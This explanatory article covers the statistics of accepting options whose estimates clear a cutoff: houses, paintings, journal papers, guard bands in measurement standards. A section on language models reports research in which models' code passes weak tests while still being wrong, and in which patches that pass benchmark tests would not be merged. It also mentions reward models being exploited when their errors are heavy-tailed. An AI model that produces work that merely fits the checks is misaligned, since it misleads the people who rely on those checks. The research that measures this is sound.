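The density of true values can also have a gap at the threshold t. Suppose a museum is offered paintings of which 20% are genuine and worth t + d, while 80% are copies worth t − d. A painting valued at t is either a genuine one undervalued by d or a copy overvalued by d. If the noise is symmetric, these two errors are equally likely, so 80% of paintings valued at t are copies, however accurate the valuer is.

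The slope rule doesn't apply because no painting is actually worth t. With a smooth density, the at-threshold rate approaches 50% as the noise vanishes, but here it stays at 80%. But a very accurate valuer would almost never value a painting at t, so this high rate would affect very few purchases.

With normal noise, the odds that a painting valued at x is a copy are

4·exp(−2d(x − t)/e²) to 1

The odds against the painting being genuine fall quickly as the valuation rises if d is large compared with e. When d equals e, the museum needs a valuation 0.69e above t for an even chance that the painting is genuine. When d is 2e, it needs a valuation only 0.35e above t.

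| Distance of each group from t | Copies among paintings valued at t | Copies among all accepted paintings |
|---|---|---|
| e | 80% | 43% |
| 2e | 80% | 8.5% |
| 3e | 80% | 0.5% |

A museum that knew only the at-threshold rate couldn't tell whether its collection was nearly half copies or almost entirely genuine. It would also need to know how many valuations fall near the threshold. About 6% of accepted paintings have valuations within a quarter of e above t when d is 2e, compared with 19% when d equals e.

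### When very high estimates are suspect too

So far the noise has been normal, except for the proportional errors in the book example. With normal noise, a higher estimate always suggests a better option, and the options that barely pass are the most likely of those that pass to fall short. Either statement can be false when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

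This variant of the running example keeps its options and threshold, and the surveyor's errors usually have a standard deviation of 0.5. But for one house in 20 she makes a blunder, such as using the plans of a different house, and her error comes from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5. The buyer can't tell which valuations are blunders. The next table shows what happens as the buyer raises the cutoff while still wanting a house worth at least 1.

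| Cutoff | Share of houses accepted | Average true value | Accepted shortfall rate | Blunders among accepted houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.17 | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 1.38 | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.72 | 63% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.31 | 76% | 99% |

Raising the cutoff from 1 to 2 helps because it removes the houses that barely passed. Raising it further makes the result worse than with no margin. Houses truly worth 4 are so rare that nearly every valuation above 4 is a blunder, and blunders are about as likely for bad houses as for good ones.

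The same pattern appears for individual valuations. A house valued at exactly 1, the buyer's minimum, has a 68% chance of falling short. The chance drops to 13% at a valuation of 2, then rises to 21% at 3 and 67% at 4, almost as high as at the minimum.

The usual correction fails in this case. Across all houses r is 0.40, so the formula m + r(x − m) gives a true value of 1.2 for a valuation of 3 and 1.6 for a valuation of 4. The true values actually average 1.8 and 0.65. Using a single reliability figure for all houses underestimates the true value of those with good valuations and greatly overestimates it for those with extreme ones.

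A mixture of two normal curves isn't heavy-tailed, and at much higher cutoffs the average would slowly start to rise again. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) modeled a population in which half of all agents have a skill of 1, half have a skill of 0, and performance is skill plus luck. They proved that as the cutoff rises without limit, the share of skilled agents above it returns to 50%, the same as with no cutoff, if and only if luck is long-tailed. Luck is long-tailed if, when it exceeds some enormous value, it almost certainly exceeds that value plus one as well. The skilled agents' one-point advantage then makes almost no difference to who clears an enormous cutoff.

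The Cauchy distribution is a long-tailed example, with tails so heavy that it has no defined average. In a calculation from the model with Cauchy luck, the skilled make up 67% of those above a cutoff of 1, but only 55% above 5 and 53% above 10. With normal luck of standard deviation 1, they make up 76% above a cutoff of 1 and 99% above 5.

Denrell and colleagues used the model to test whether the oldest firms in an industry are the best ones to imitate. They simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. If each firm's luck was permanent and long-tailed, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. But if luck was redrawn each period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the same heavy tails. Survivors had then passed many separate tests, and the early tests, which had moderate cutoffs, remained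 informative. A chooser with heavy-tailed errors can therefore gain more from a second independent valuation than from a stricter cutoff on the first.

The shape of the errors also matters when developers train language models on human ratings. They fit a reward model, which always has some error, to predict the ratings, and commonly penalise the language model for straying too far from its original behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty doesn't solve the problem when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

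### When a stricter cutoff admits worse options

*A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) studies how general this reversal is and gives the example of a journal editor who wants to publish high-impact papers. The papers' true grades are C+ for 10%, B− for 40%, B+ for 40% and A− for 10%. Referees grade a paper correctly 80% of the time, two grades too high 10% of the time, and two grades too low 10% of the time. The best-reviewed papers are then as follows.

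| Referees' grade | Share of all papers | True grade |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1% | A− |
| A | 4% | B+ |
| A− | 8% | A− |

If the editor publishes only papers graded A or higher, four out of five are really B+ papers. If she lowers the cutoff to A−, she publishes 13% of submissions instead of 5%, and only 31% of them are B+ papers. The lower cutoff lets in a large group of accurately graded papers, which outnumber the B+ papers that were graded too high. She would do better still to accept A− and A+ but reject A, because then every paper she published would really be an A−.

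Lagziel and Lehrer prove that for any set of options whose values lie within fixed limits and are not all equal, there is some noise, symmetric around zero and independent of true value, that makes a stricter cutoff lower the average value of accepted options. Their proof uses errors that are nearly always zero but occasionally larger than the whole range of true values. Because most estimates are exact, a cutoff just below the best possible value selects mainly excellent options. A cutoff above the best possible value accepts only options with a large positive error. Such errors are equally likely for every option, so the accepted options are no better on average than a random selection.

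The theorem doesn't show that the reversal is common. It says that some noise causes it for each set of options, not that typical noise does. Lagziel and Lehrer also identify two situations that rule it out:

- The average can't fall if a higher estimate always shifts the odds toward higher true values, which statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property. Normal noise has this property whatever the option distribution, so raising the cutoff is safe for the exponential options, the builders and the paintings. The journal's reviews lack it, because an A is worse news than an A−.
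- The average also can't fall while the cutoff is further below the average option than the largest possible error. Every option that a small increase in the cutoff removes is then truly below average.

The second result means the reversal is mainly a problem for strict cutoffs, which also produce the most shortfalls when the noise is normal.

When a threshold rule works badly, extra randomness can improve the selection. *Screening Dominance* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows this for noise with two possible values and compares the effect to a "lucky coin toss". Suppose the journal's editor insists on a cutoff of A but first flips a coin for each paper, moving its grade up or down by one. Half of the papers graded A− now pass and half of those graded A fail, so the share of true A− papers among those published rises from 20% to 71%. Lu and Smits's proof that noise can't help at a fixed selection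 rate doesn't apply to an added coin toss, because it covers only errors that change in scale.

*Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (Heinsalu, 2019) strengthens the result for a wide class of errors. If true values have an upper limit, and large errors become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution, then beyond some point higher estimates imply both a lower average true value and a lower chance of meeting any standard below that limit. If the tail is exactly exponential, all estimates beyond that point are equally informative.

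The skill model with Cauchy luck satisfies these conditions, since nobody's skill exceeds 1. An agent who scores 2 has a 71% chance of being skilled, but this falls to 60% for a score of 5 and 55% for a score of 10. Any score above 1 requires some luck, and the further the score is above 1, the less it matters whether the agent's skill is 0 or 1.

Heinsalu applies the argument in reverse to tax evasion. A taxpayer who declares very little wealth may be poor, or may be rich and hiding most of it. In one dataset the paper cites, people in the lowest tenth of declared wealth had more total wealth than people in the next tenth. A government that gives grants to people whose declared wealth is below a limit could therefore end up with richer recipients, on average, if it lowered the limit.

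The theorem doesn't cover normally distributed options, which have no upper or lower limit. Heinsalu leaves open whether the full reversal, at every standard, can occur when both values and errors are unbounded in both directions. A weaker reversal can occur in that case, as it does for the surveyor who makes blunders.

### When some options are measured less accurately

The surveyor's blunders act like heavy-tailed noise only because the buyer can't identify them. Often the chooser can see that some estimates are less reliable than others but treats them all alike. A poorly measured option is then more likely to pass a high cutoff than an equally good one measured well.

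Suppose half of the houses in the running example had a full survey, with noise of 0.5, and the other half had a quick valuation from the street, with noise of 2. True values have the same distribution in both groups.

| Cutoff | Quick valuations among accepted houses | Shortfall rate, full survey | Shortfall rate, quick valuation | Shortfall rate, all accepted houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 33% | 71% | 57% |
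| 2 | 83% | 3% | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 96% | Under 0.1% | 58% | 56% |

A stricter cutoff makes both groups safer, but the overall rate hardly changes because the accepted houses increasingly come from the riskier group. If the buyer knows which valuations were quick, she can correct each estimate by multiplying it by its reliability, which is 0.8 for a full survey and 0.2 for a quick valuation. A surveyed house then needs an estimate of 1.25 to be worth 1 on average, while a house with a quick valuation needs an estimate of 5, which only about 1% of quick valuations reach.

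A similar effect can make the most successful people less impressive than those just behind them. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied performance that depends partly on earlier success. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, their model has five million players who each play 50 rounds. Success or failure in one round makes the same result more likely in the next. Players differ in skill and in how strongly one round affects the next. The players just below the top are often more skilled than those at the very top.

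A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose a player with a skill of 0.8 wins each round with that probability, regardless of earlier rounds. She wins all 50 about once in 70,000 games. Another player has a skill of only 0.4, but each result after the first has a 90% chance of being copied from the previous round. He wins all 50 about once in 52 games. A perfect record is therefore much better evidence of strong carry-over between rounds than of skill. A record of 40 wins is easier to achieve without carry-over, so it is better evidence of skill.

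*A normative theory of luck* describes the model as a strong version of the case for distrusting success, because exceptional results can be evidence against merit, not just weak evidence for it. In the simplified game, though, a perfect record is misleading because players differ in how strongly one round affects the next, and a perfect record can be a sign that this carry-over is unusually strong. An observer who knew each player's carry-over could remove this source of error by comparing only players with the same amount.

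## Measured cases: language models that resample until a test passes

A programmer can ask a language model for the same piece of code many times, run each version through a set of tests, and keep the first one that passes. Researchers call this resampling and call the tests a verifier. A program that does this is a first-acceptable satisficer, and it uses the test result as an imperfect estimate of whether the code is right. Researchers can check both the accepted and rejected versions against a stricter standard, which a house buyer can seldom do.

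Unlike a surveyor's valuation, which is a number, most code tests give only a pass or a fail, so they don't show how far an answer cleared the cutoff. We can use the results to calculate the accepted shortfall rate, which here is the share of passing answers that are wrong, but not the rate for answers that barely passed. We also can't raise the cutoff, so the only way to be stricter is to add tests.

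### Ordinary tests against stricter ones

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each exercise comes with a few ordinary tests, and other researchers later added much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the ordinary tests as the verifier and counted an answer as correct only if it also passed the thorough ones. They collected at least 200 answers from each model per HumanEval exercise, and 50 per MBPP exercise.

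The study included CodeGen and GPT-3.5 from 2022; Code Llama, CodeGen2, CodeT5+, Vicuna and Mistral 7B from 2023; and Phi-3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from 2024. It also included several of Cohere's Command models from those years.

One exercise is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An answer from CodeGen did this but also cut off the decimals, so 2.5 became 2. The answer passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

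Many answers that passed the ordinary tests were wrong. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than 10% of the passing answers were wrong. For the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, about a quarter of the wrong answers on HumanEval passed.

The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing answers that were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across model families. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still be less accurate than GPT-4o answering once.

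Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile code that happens to fit the tests. But a difference in base rates would produce the same pattern. Suppose 25% of wrong answers pass, whichever model wrote them. If a model is right 90% of the time, about 3% of its passing answers are wrong. If it is right 30% of the time, 37% are. The tests catch the same share of wrong answers in both cases, but the weaker model produces more wrong answers. To show that weaker models make mistakes that are harder to catch, researchers would have to compare the share of each model's wrong answers that pass.

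### Why more attempts don't raise the ceiling

Take a single exercise. Let p be the chance that one answer is correct, a the chance that a correct answer passes, and b the chance that a wrong answer passes. Over many draws, a share pa of the answers are correct and pass, and a share (1 − p)b are wrong and pass. The program returns the first passing answer, which is a random draw from these two groups. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is correct is

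pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Extra attempts make the program more likely to find an answer that passes, but they don't make that answer more trustworthy.

The figures that Stroebl and colleagues give for the small Llama model show how low the ceiling on accuracy can be. They divide the exercises into easy ones, which the model gets right 87% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 13% of the time. Every correct answer passes the tests, and so do 25% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers to hard exercises, 130 correct ones and about 218 wrong ones pass, so only 37% of passing answers are correct, compared with 96% for easy exercises. Since 58% of the exercises are easy, the model is right 56% of the time with one unchecked answer, and at most 72% of the time if it resamples until an answer passes, even with unlimited attempts.

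Tests that reject more wrong answers raise the ceiling. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong answers. If these verifiers passed every correct answer, the ceilings for the hard exercises would be 17%, 23% and 37%. Raising the ceiling to 90% would require a verifier that rejects about 98% of wrong answers.

When b is zero, the ceiling is 100%. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of proof checkers for formal mathematics, which pass only valid proofs. Such a checker might reject some valid proofs, but that matters much less, because the program can keep drawing until one passes.

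### Why later passes are less trustworthy

Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of passing answers that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. They call this surprising at first, since the draws are independent, but it happens because the mix of exercises changes. Most easy exercises get a passing answer on the first attempt, so those left are mainly hard. With the figures above, hard exercises make up 42% of the set at the start and 83% of those left after one attempt.

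The next table follows 100 exercises through this process.

| Attempt that passes | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9 | 11.0 | 16% |
| Second | 8.5 | 6.1 | 42% |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.9 | 58% |
| Fourth | 1.6 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Fifth or later | 2.9 | 4.8 | 63% |

A string of failed samples is a reason to trust the eventual pass less, just as a string of rejected houses is for a buyer who doesn't know how good the local houses usually are.

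When wrong answers do harm, it can be better to stop early. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile, because it adds 8.5 correct answers and 6.1 wrong ones, but a third does more harm than good. If the harm is twice the benefit, the programmer should stop after one attempt. If it is more than about five times the benefit, she shouldn't use the model at all.

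Stroebl and colleagues also tried this with real answers, using 200 for each HumanEval exercise and shuffling them 1,000 times. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero to eight times the benefit of a correct one. When the penalty was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though they counted computing time as free.

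The best number of attempts varied more between models when wrong answers did little harm. For Code Llama and the Command models, the share of wrong passes rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also don't claim to know how much harm a wrong answer does in practice, and a bug in a bank's security software is clearly worse than one in a student's homework.

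### Blind spots and missing margins

Test errors are partly systematic, unlike the surveyor's random errors. If none of the tests use decimals, an answer that wrongly cuts off decimals will pass every time, and rerunning the same tests won't catch the error.

A second check helps only if it catches wrong answers that the first one misses. Suppose the programmer adds another set of tests that also misses 25% of wrong answers. If the two sets' errors are independent, about 6% of wrong answers pass both, and the ceiling on the hard exercises rises from 37% to 71%. The ceiling stays at 37% if both sets miss the same answers.

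The thorough tests can be wrong too. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP exercises on which every passing answer from every model failed the thorough tests. These failures were mainly due to a fault in how the thorough tests handled large numbers. Some of the remaining exercises don't specify what to do with unusual input, such as an empty list, so a few of the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

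An answer that fails one of the thorough tests counts as wrong, just like an answer that fails all of them. The results also don't record how close a passing answer came to failing the ordinary tests. The study therefore shows that many accepted answers can be unacceptable, but not whether the ones that barely passed are the worst. Measuring that would require a verifier with a graded score.

### Verifiers that give a score

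Some verifiers produce a score. For example, a second language model can rate each answer between 0 and 1, and the program can take the first answer rated at or above a cutoff. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives how accurate this procedure is on a given question.

The formula for the ceiling still applies, but a and b now depend on the cutoff. Plotting a against b for every cutoff gives the verifier's ROC curve, a standard way of showing how well a score separates two groups. As the cutoff rises, both a and b usually shrink toward zero, so what matters is the ratio between them. Let L be the ratio at the very highest scores, meaning how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to receive such a score. As the cutoff rises, accuracy approaches

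Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

For a hard exercise with p = 0.13, this limit is 75% if L is 20 and 37% if L is 4. If L is 1, the limit is 13%, the same as with no check at all, because wrong answers are as likely as correct ones to get top marks. In the example of genuine and copied paintings with normal noise, L had no upper limit, so a strict enough cutoff would have excluded nearly all the copies. But if a language model gives some wrong answers its highest rating, even the strictest cutoff will let them through.

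Dorner and colleagues also studied a maximiser, which draws a fixed number of answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its accuracy approaches the same limit. Under weak assumptions, the satisficer is more accurate for the same average number of draws.

Results from the first few draws are a poor guide to this limit. Accuracy depends on how well the verifier picks out the worst answers when the cutoff is low, and on how well it separates the best answers from convincing wrong ones when the cutoff is high. A verifier can be good at the first task and bad at the second. When Qwen3-1.7B, a model from 2025, answered one school mathematics question, two verifiers gave similar gains over the first few draws and then diverged. Dorner and colleagues confirmed their main results on two sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen3 and Llama models.

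### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

In mathematics, the usual check compares a model's final answer with the known one. A model can get the right answer by making two mistakes that cancel out, or by guessing a pattern it never proves. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, a Microsoft study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked human annotators to check solutions step by step for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The annotators could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer.

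The problems came from three collections, ranging from high-school competitions to olympiads. The models, all released in 2024, were three sizes of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and three of Qwen2.5-Math. Wang and colleagues found correct answers with flawed reasoning across all the models, problem sets and sampling methods, and drawing more solutions didn't fix this. Checking by other models wasn't a good substitute for the annotators, since even GPT-4o did poorly at spotting the flawed solutions.

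Most of the sampling methods chose the solution with the best score or the most support, so they weren't satisficers. But Wang and colleagues also examined pass@N, a common measure that counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right final answer. This is the success rate of a satisficer that checks answers against the key and stops after N failed tries. They found pass@N more vulnerable to flawed solutions than the other measures, which suggests that repeated sampling can achieve much less than automatic scores indicate.

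Whether a flawed solution is acceptable depends on its use. An engineer who needs only the final number may not care how the model found it, but a teacher who wants a worked solution does, as does a developer who plans to train another model on the reasoning.

### Code that maintainers would not merge

Passing every test is also not enough to get code into a real project. Maintainers decide what to merge, and they want code that is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automated tests with human judgement.

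The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed changes to the code) and judged that none could be merged as they stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the average time the original work took.

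Four patches are too few to give a reliable rate. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain no good ones about 6% of the time.

The second study was much larger. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The models were:

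- Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024)
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025)
- Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)
- GPT-5 (August 2025)
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)

The maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. But their judgments were inconsistent, since they accepted only 68% of the 47 previously merged human patches that METR had mixed in unlabeled. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

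The adjustment divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject some good patches but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a 34% acceptance rate would mean that only 41% of the patches were good.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them couldn't show that the fix worked.

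Many of the rejections in METR's study were for poor code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. These patches may have worked. If so, the gap came from a difference in standards more than from noise in the tests, and running the same tests more carefully would not have closed it. Other patches broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

The agents in METR's studies made one attempt at each task rather than resampling until they passed. For any one issue, resampling wouldn't change the share of passing patches that are bad. Across many issues, it would probably raise the overall share, because it would add passing patches for the harder issues. On the other hand, the agents didn't get feedback from reviewers, which human developers usually do. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models can't write code that maintainers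 would merge.

The benchmark's tests come from the original developers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, so a good patch that solves the problem differently can fail. METR looked for this error in 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. However, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

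### Evidence from 2026

METR notes that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might give different results. If their single attempts are more accurate and the tests catch mistakes at the same rate, Bayes' rule implies that a smaller share of their passing answers will be wrong on the same tasks. But developers give better models harder tasks, which pushes that share back up.

*SecProbe (2026)* examined coding agents' repairs to security flaws. Of 100 patches that passed the tests, a security expert judged eight incomplete. The true share may be higher, because the expert reviewed only patches whose two ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100. Even 8% could be serious, because one incomplete repair may be enough for an attacker.

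Snorkel AI (2026), a company with its own coding benchmark, reported that three models from 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced what it calls a "tasteful" solution to 33 tasks, or 34.7%. The rates don't show how many other solutions passed the tests but fell short. The models didn't all succeed on the same tasks, though, and for 55 tasks, or about 58%, at least one model produced a tasteful solution. A program that took one answer from each model could reach 58% only if its verifier could tell which answers were tasteful.

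## How far the cutoff must move, and what that costs

A house buyer can raise her cutoff, unlike a program that checks code with pass-or-fail tests. In the running example, a cutoff equal to the acceptability threshold of 1 passes 24% of the houses, and 55% of those are unacceptable. If the errors are normally distributed, she can make this share as small as she likes by raising the cutoff, but each increase also rejects more acceptable houses. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a stricter cutoff can increase the share of unacceptable houses among those that pass.

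### Accepting on expected true value

The mildest correction is to replace each estimate x with a calibrated one, m + r(x − m), and accept the option if the result is at least t. Setting the calibrated estimate equal to t and solving for x gives the cutoff for the original estimates:

m + (t − m)/r

In the running example this is 1/0.5, or 2. In the exam with a pass mark of 70, it is 60 + 10/0.64, or 75.6.

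At a cutoff of 2, about 8% of the houses pass. Their original estimates average 2.64, but their true values and calibrated estimates both average 1.32, so a buyer who believes the calibrated figures should expect no disappointment. The same correction works for a maximiser. In his lecture *The optimizer's curse*, Ben-Haim credits Smith and Winkler with showing that the curse disappears when the chooser ranks options by their expected true values instead of their estimates.

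Even with the disappointment removed, a house estimated at exactly 2 has an even chance of being unacceptable, and 34% of all the houses that pass are unacceptable.

The calibrated cutoff is right for a buyer who gains as much from a surplus of value as she loses from an equal shortfall. If she loses more from the shortfall, she needs a higher cutoff.

Calibration can also lower the cutoff. In the city where 84% of restaurants are clean enough, the threshold is −1 and the calibrated cutoff is −2. A restaurant rated between the two is probably better than its rating. Lowering the cutoff lets 92% of restaurants pass instead of 76%, but it raises the share of passing restaurants that aren't clean enough from 7% to 12%. The original cutoff is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to avoid getting ill.

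The economist Edward Lazear argued in 2004 that firms make a similar correction when they promote people. A worker who has just met the standard for promotion has probably had some good luck, so her performance tends to drop afterwards. This can look like the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. In his account, firms usually raise the standard to compensate, and they raise it further when luck has a larger effect on performance. Performance still drops after promotion, because the workers who meet the higher standard have also been lucky on average. In the running example, original estimates exceed true values by 0.92 on average at the naive cutoff and by 1.32 at the calibrated one.

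### Guard bands

Engineers usually protect against shortfalls with a *guard band*, a margin between the threshold for true values and the stricter cutoff for measured ones. They commonly make it twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement, or 2e here. According to the OIML guide, this is meant to limit the chance of wrongly accepting any item to 2.3%. The risk is highest for an accepted item measured exactly at the cutoff, two standard deviations above the threshold. Its true value has a 2.3% chance of being below the threshold, because that share of a normal curve lies more than two standard deviations below the mean.

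The guide takes this margin from ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, which has since changed. *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* (Shakarji and Phillips, 2015) described a proposal to shrink the guard band to 82.5% of its usual width, or about 1.65e. ISO adopted a rule of this kind in the standard's third edition, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), which it confirmed in 2023. By default, an inspector must now be at least 95% sure that a part meets its specification.

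Both percentages hold only if we ignore how good such items usually are. The introduction to the standard, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), states that the rules deliberately leave out any prior knowledge of the possible values, such as how much the parts vary.

If true values and errors are normal, we can calculate the real risk at the cutoff. Suppose the guard band is g times the noise, so the cutoff is t + ge. The chance that an option estimated exactly there falls short is

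Φ(k√(1 − r) − g√r)

The first term comes from the shortfall rate at the threshold, and the second is the protection the guard band adds. When r is close to 1, the formula gives about Φ(−g), which is 2.3% for g = 2.

In the running example, a guard band of 2e puts the cutoff at 3. A house estimated at 3 is worth 1.5 on average and has a 24% chance of falling short, about ten times the intended maximum. With the newer guard band of 1.65e, the chance is 32%, not the intended 5%.

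A fixed guard band can also be too wide. In the OIML guide's example of a resistor factory, most of the resistors produced are good. A guard band of 2e at each limit would reduce the risk at the cutoff to about 0.8%, well below the 2.3% the inspectors were willing to accept, but about 25 good resistors would fail inspection for every 100 produced. The factory's guard band is a quarter as wide, and only seven good resistors fail per 100 produced.

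The guide's ball-bearing manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of all its bearings to be bad ones that pass. Using what it knows about the distribution of true values in its production, it finds that a guard band of 1.3e is enough. It therefore rejects any bearing with a measured sideways motion above about 1.7 micrometres, when the limit is 2.

A guard band can also protect against the opposite mistake. Police may want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. By the guide's calculation, if the limit is 100 km/h and the radar's standard uncertainty is 2%, they should issue tickets only at measured speeds of 107 km/h or more.

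ISO's rules leave a zone around each limit where a measurement can prove neither that a part is good nor that it is bad. Neither a supplier who must show that the part is good nor a customer who must show that it is bad can rely on such a measurement. Similarly, a buyer who wants evidence that a house is good enough can't count an estimate slightly above her minimum as a pass.

### A cutoff that uses the option distribution

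To achieve a chosen risk at the cutoff, the buyer has to combine the guard band with calibration.

1. Choose the largest acceptable chance that an option exactly at the cutoff falls short, and find the z for which Φ(−z) equals that chance. For 5%, z is 1.645.
2. The true values of options with the same estimate have a standard deviation of s√(1 − r). Their average must therefore be at least t + z·s√(1 − r).
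3. The average true value of options estimated at x is m + r(x − m). Setting this equal to the amount in step 2 and solving for x gives the cutoff:

m + (t + z·s√(1 − r) − m)/r

When z is 0, the formula gives the calibrated cutoff. When z is positive, it adds a margin for the uncertainty that remains after calibration. That margin is divided by r because only part of any increase in the estimate reflects an increase in the true value.

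In the running example, a 5% risk requires an average true value of 1 + 1.645 × 0.707, or 2.16. Dividing by 0.5 gives a cutoff of 4.33, more than three units above the threshold. Only about one house in 900 passes, although one in six is acceptable.

The buyer can lower the cutoff a little by limiting the share of accepted houses that are unacceptable, instead of the risk for a house right at the cutoff. A cutoff of 3.98 keeps this share to 5%, but only about 0.24% of houses pass it.

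The tolerable risk depends on what is at stake. Suppose an acceptable house brings a fixed gain and an unacceptable one brings a fixed loss, and ignore the value of continuing to search. It is then worth accepting a house with a chance p of being unacceptable if

p ≤ gain/(gain + loss)

If the gain from buying an acceptable house equals the loss from buying an unacceptable one, the limit on the chance that the house is unacceptable is 50%. A limit of 5% makes sense when the loss is 19 times the gain. A buyer who demands 95% certainty when the loss is smaller than that will turn down many houses worth buying.

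The next table compares the four cutoffs in the running example and shows what happens if the surveyor halves her errors, which raises r to 0.8.

| Rule | Cutoff, e = 1 | Acceptable options that pass | Accepted shortfall rate | Cutoff, e = 0.5 | Acceptable options that pass | Accepted shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff equals threshold | 1 | 68% | 55% | 1 | 78% | 33% |
| Calibrated estimate | 2 | 33% | 34% | 1.25 | 64% | 22% |
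| Guard band of 2e | 3 | 9% | 16% | 2 | 22% | 3% |
| 5% risk at the cutoff | 4.33 | 0.7% | 3% | 2.17 | 16% | 2% |

Halving the survey noise lowers the shortfall rate among accepted houses by almost the same amount as doubling the cutoff from 1 to 2. But 78% of acceptable houses pass when the noise is halved, compared with only 33% when the cutoff is doubled. If a house estimated exactly at the cutoff is to have a 5% risk of falling short, halving the noise lowers the required cutoff from 4.33 to 2.17, and about 2.6% of all houses pass instead of 0.1%.

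These differences affect how long a buyer must search. With the original noise, she examines on average about four houses before one passes at a cutoff of 1, 13 at a cutoff of 2, 59 at a cutoff of 3 and 900 at a cutoff of 4.33. With the better survey, she needs to examine about 38 for the same 5% risk. If only 20 houses are for sale, the chance that none passes is 19% at a cutoff of 2, 71% at 3 and 98% at 4.33.

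Better measurement can therefore be worth more than a stricter cutoff, which reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. The OIML guide gives the example of a factory that has no guard band and whose production is centred between two limits. Making its measurements five times as precise cuts the share of items that are bad but pass from about 0.1% to 0.04%, and the share that are good but fail from about 1.5% to 0.07%. The guide adds that this is worthwhile only if it saves more money on mistakes than the better equipment costs. The same test applies to a buyer considering a more expensive survey.

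### Measuring again

The buyer can commission a second, independent valuation of only the houses that passed the first, instead of paying for better surveys of every house.

Suppose a surveyor values 1,000 houses once each and puts 240 of them at 1 or more. A second surveyor, whose errors are as large as the first's but independent of them, then values those 240. The first valuations of these houses averaged 1.83, but the second average 0.92, which is also the houses' average true value. As with the students' second exam paper, selection hasn't inflated the new results, so the buyer can use the gap between the two averages to estimate how much disappointment to expect before buying anything.

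Averaging the two valuations is better than the simplest rule, which requires both to reach 1. The average has an error variance of 0.5, so its reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and its calibrated cutoff is 1.5.

| Rule | Acceptable houses accepted | Unacceptable houses accepted | Accepted shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valuation of at least 1 | 108 | 132 | 55% |
| One valuation of at least 2 | 52 | 27 | 34% |
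| Two valuations, both at least 1 | 76 | 37 | 33% |
| First valuation at least 1, average at least 1.5 | 73 | 27 | 27% |

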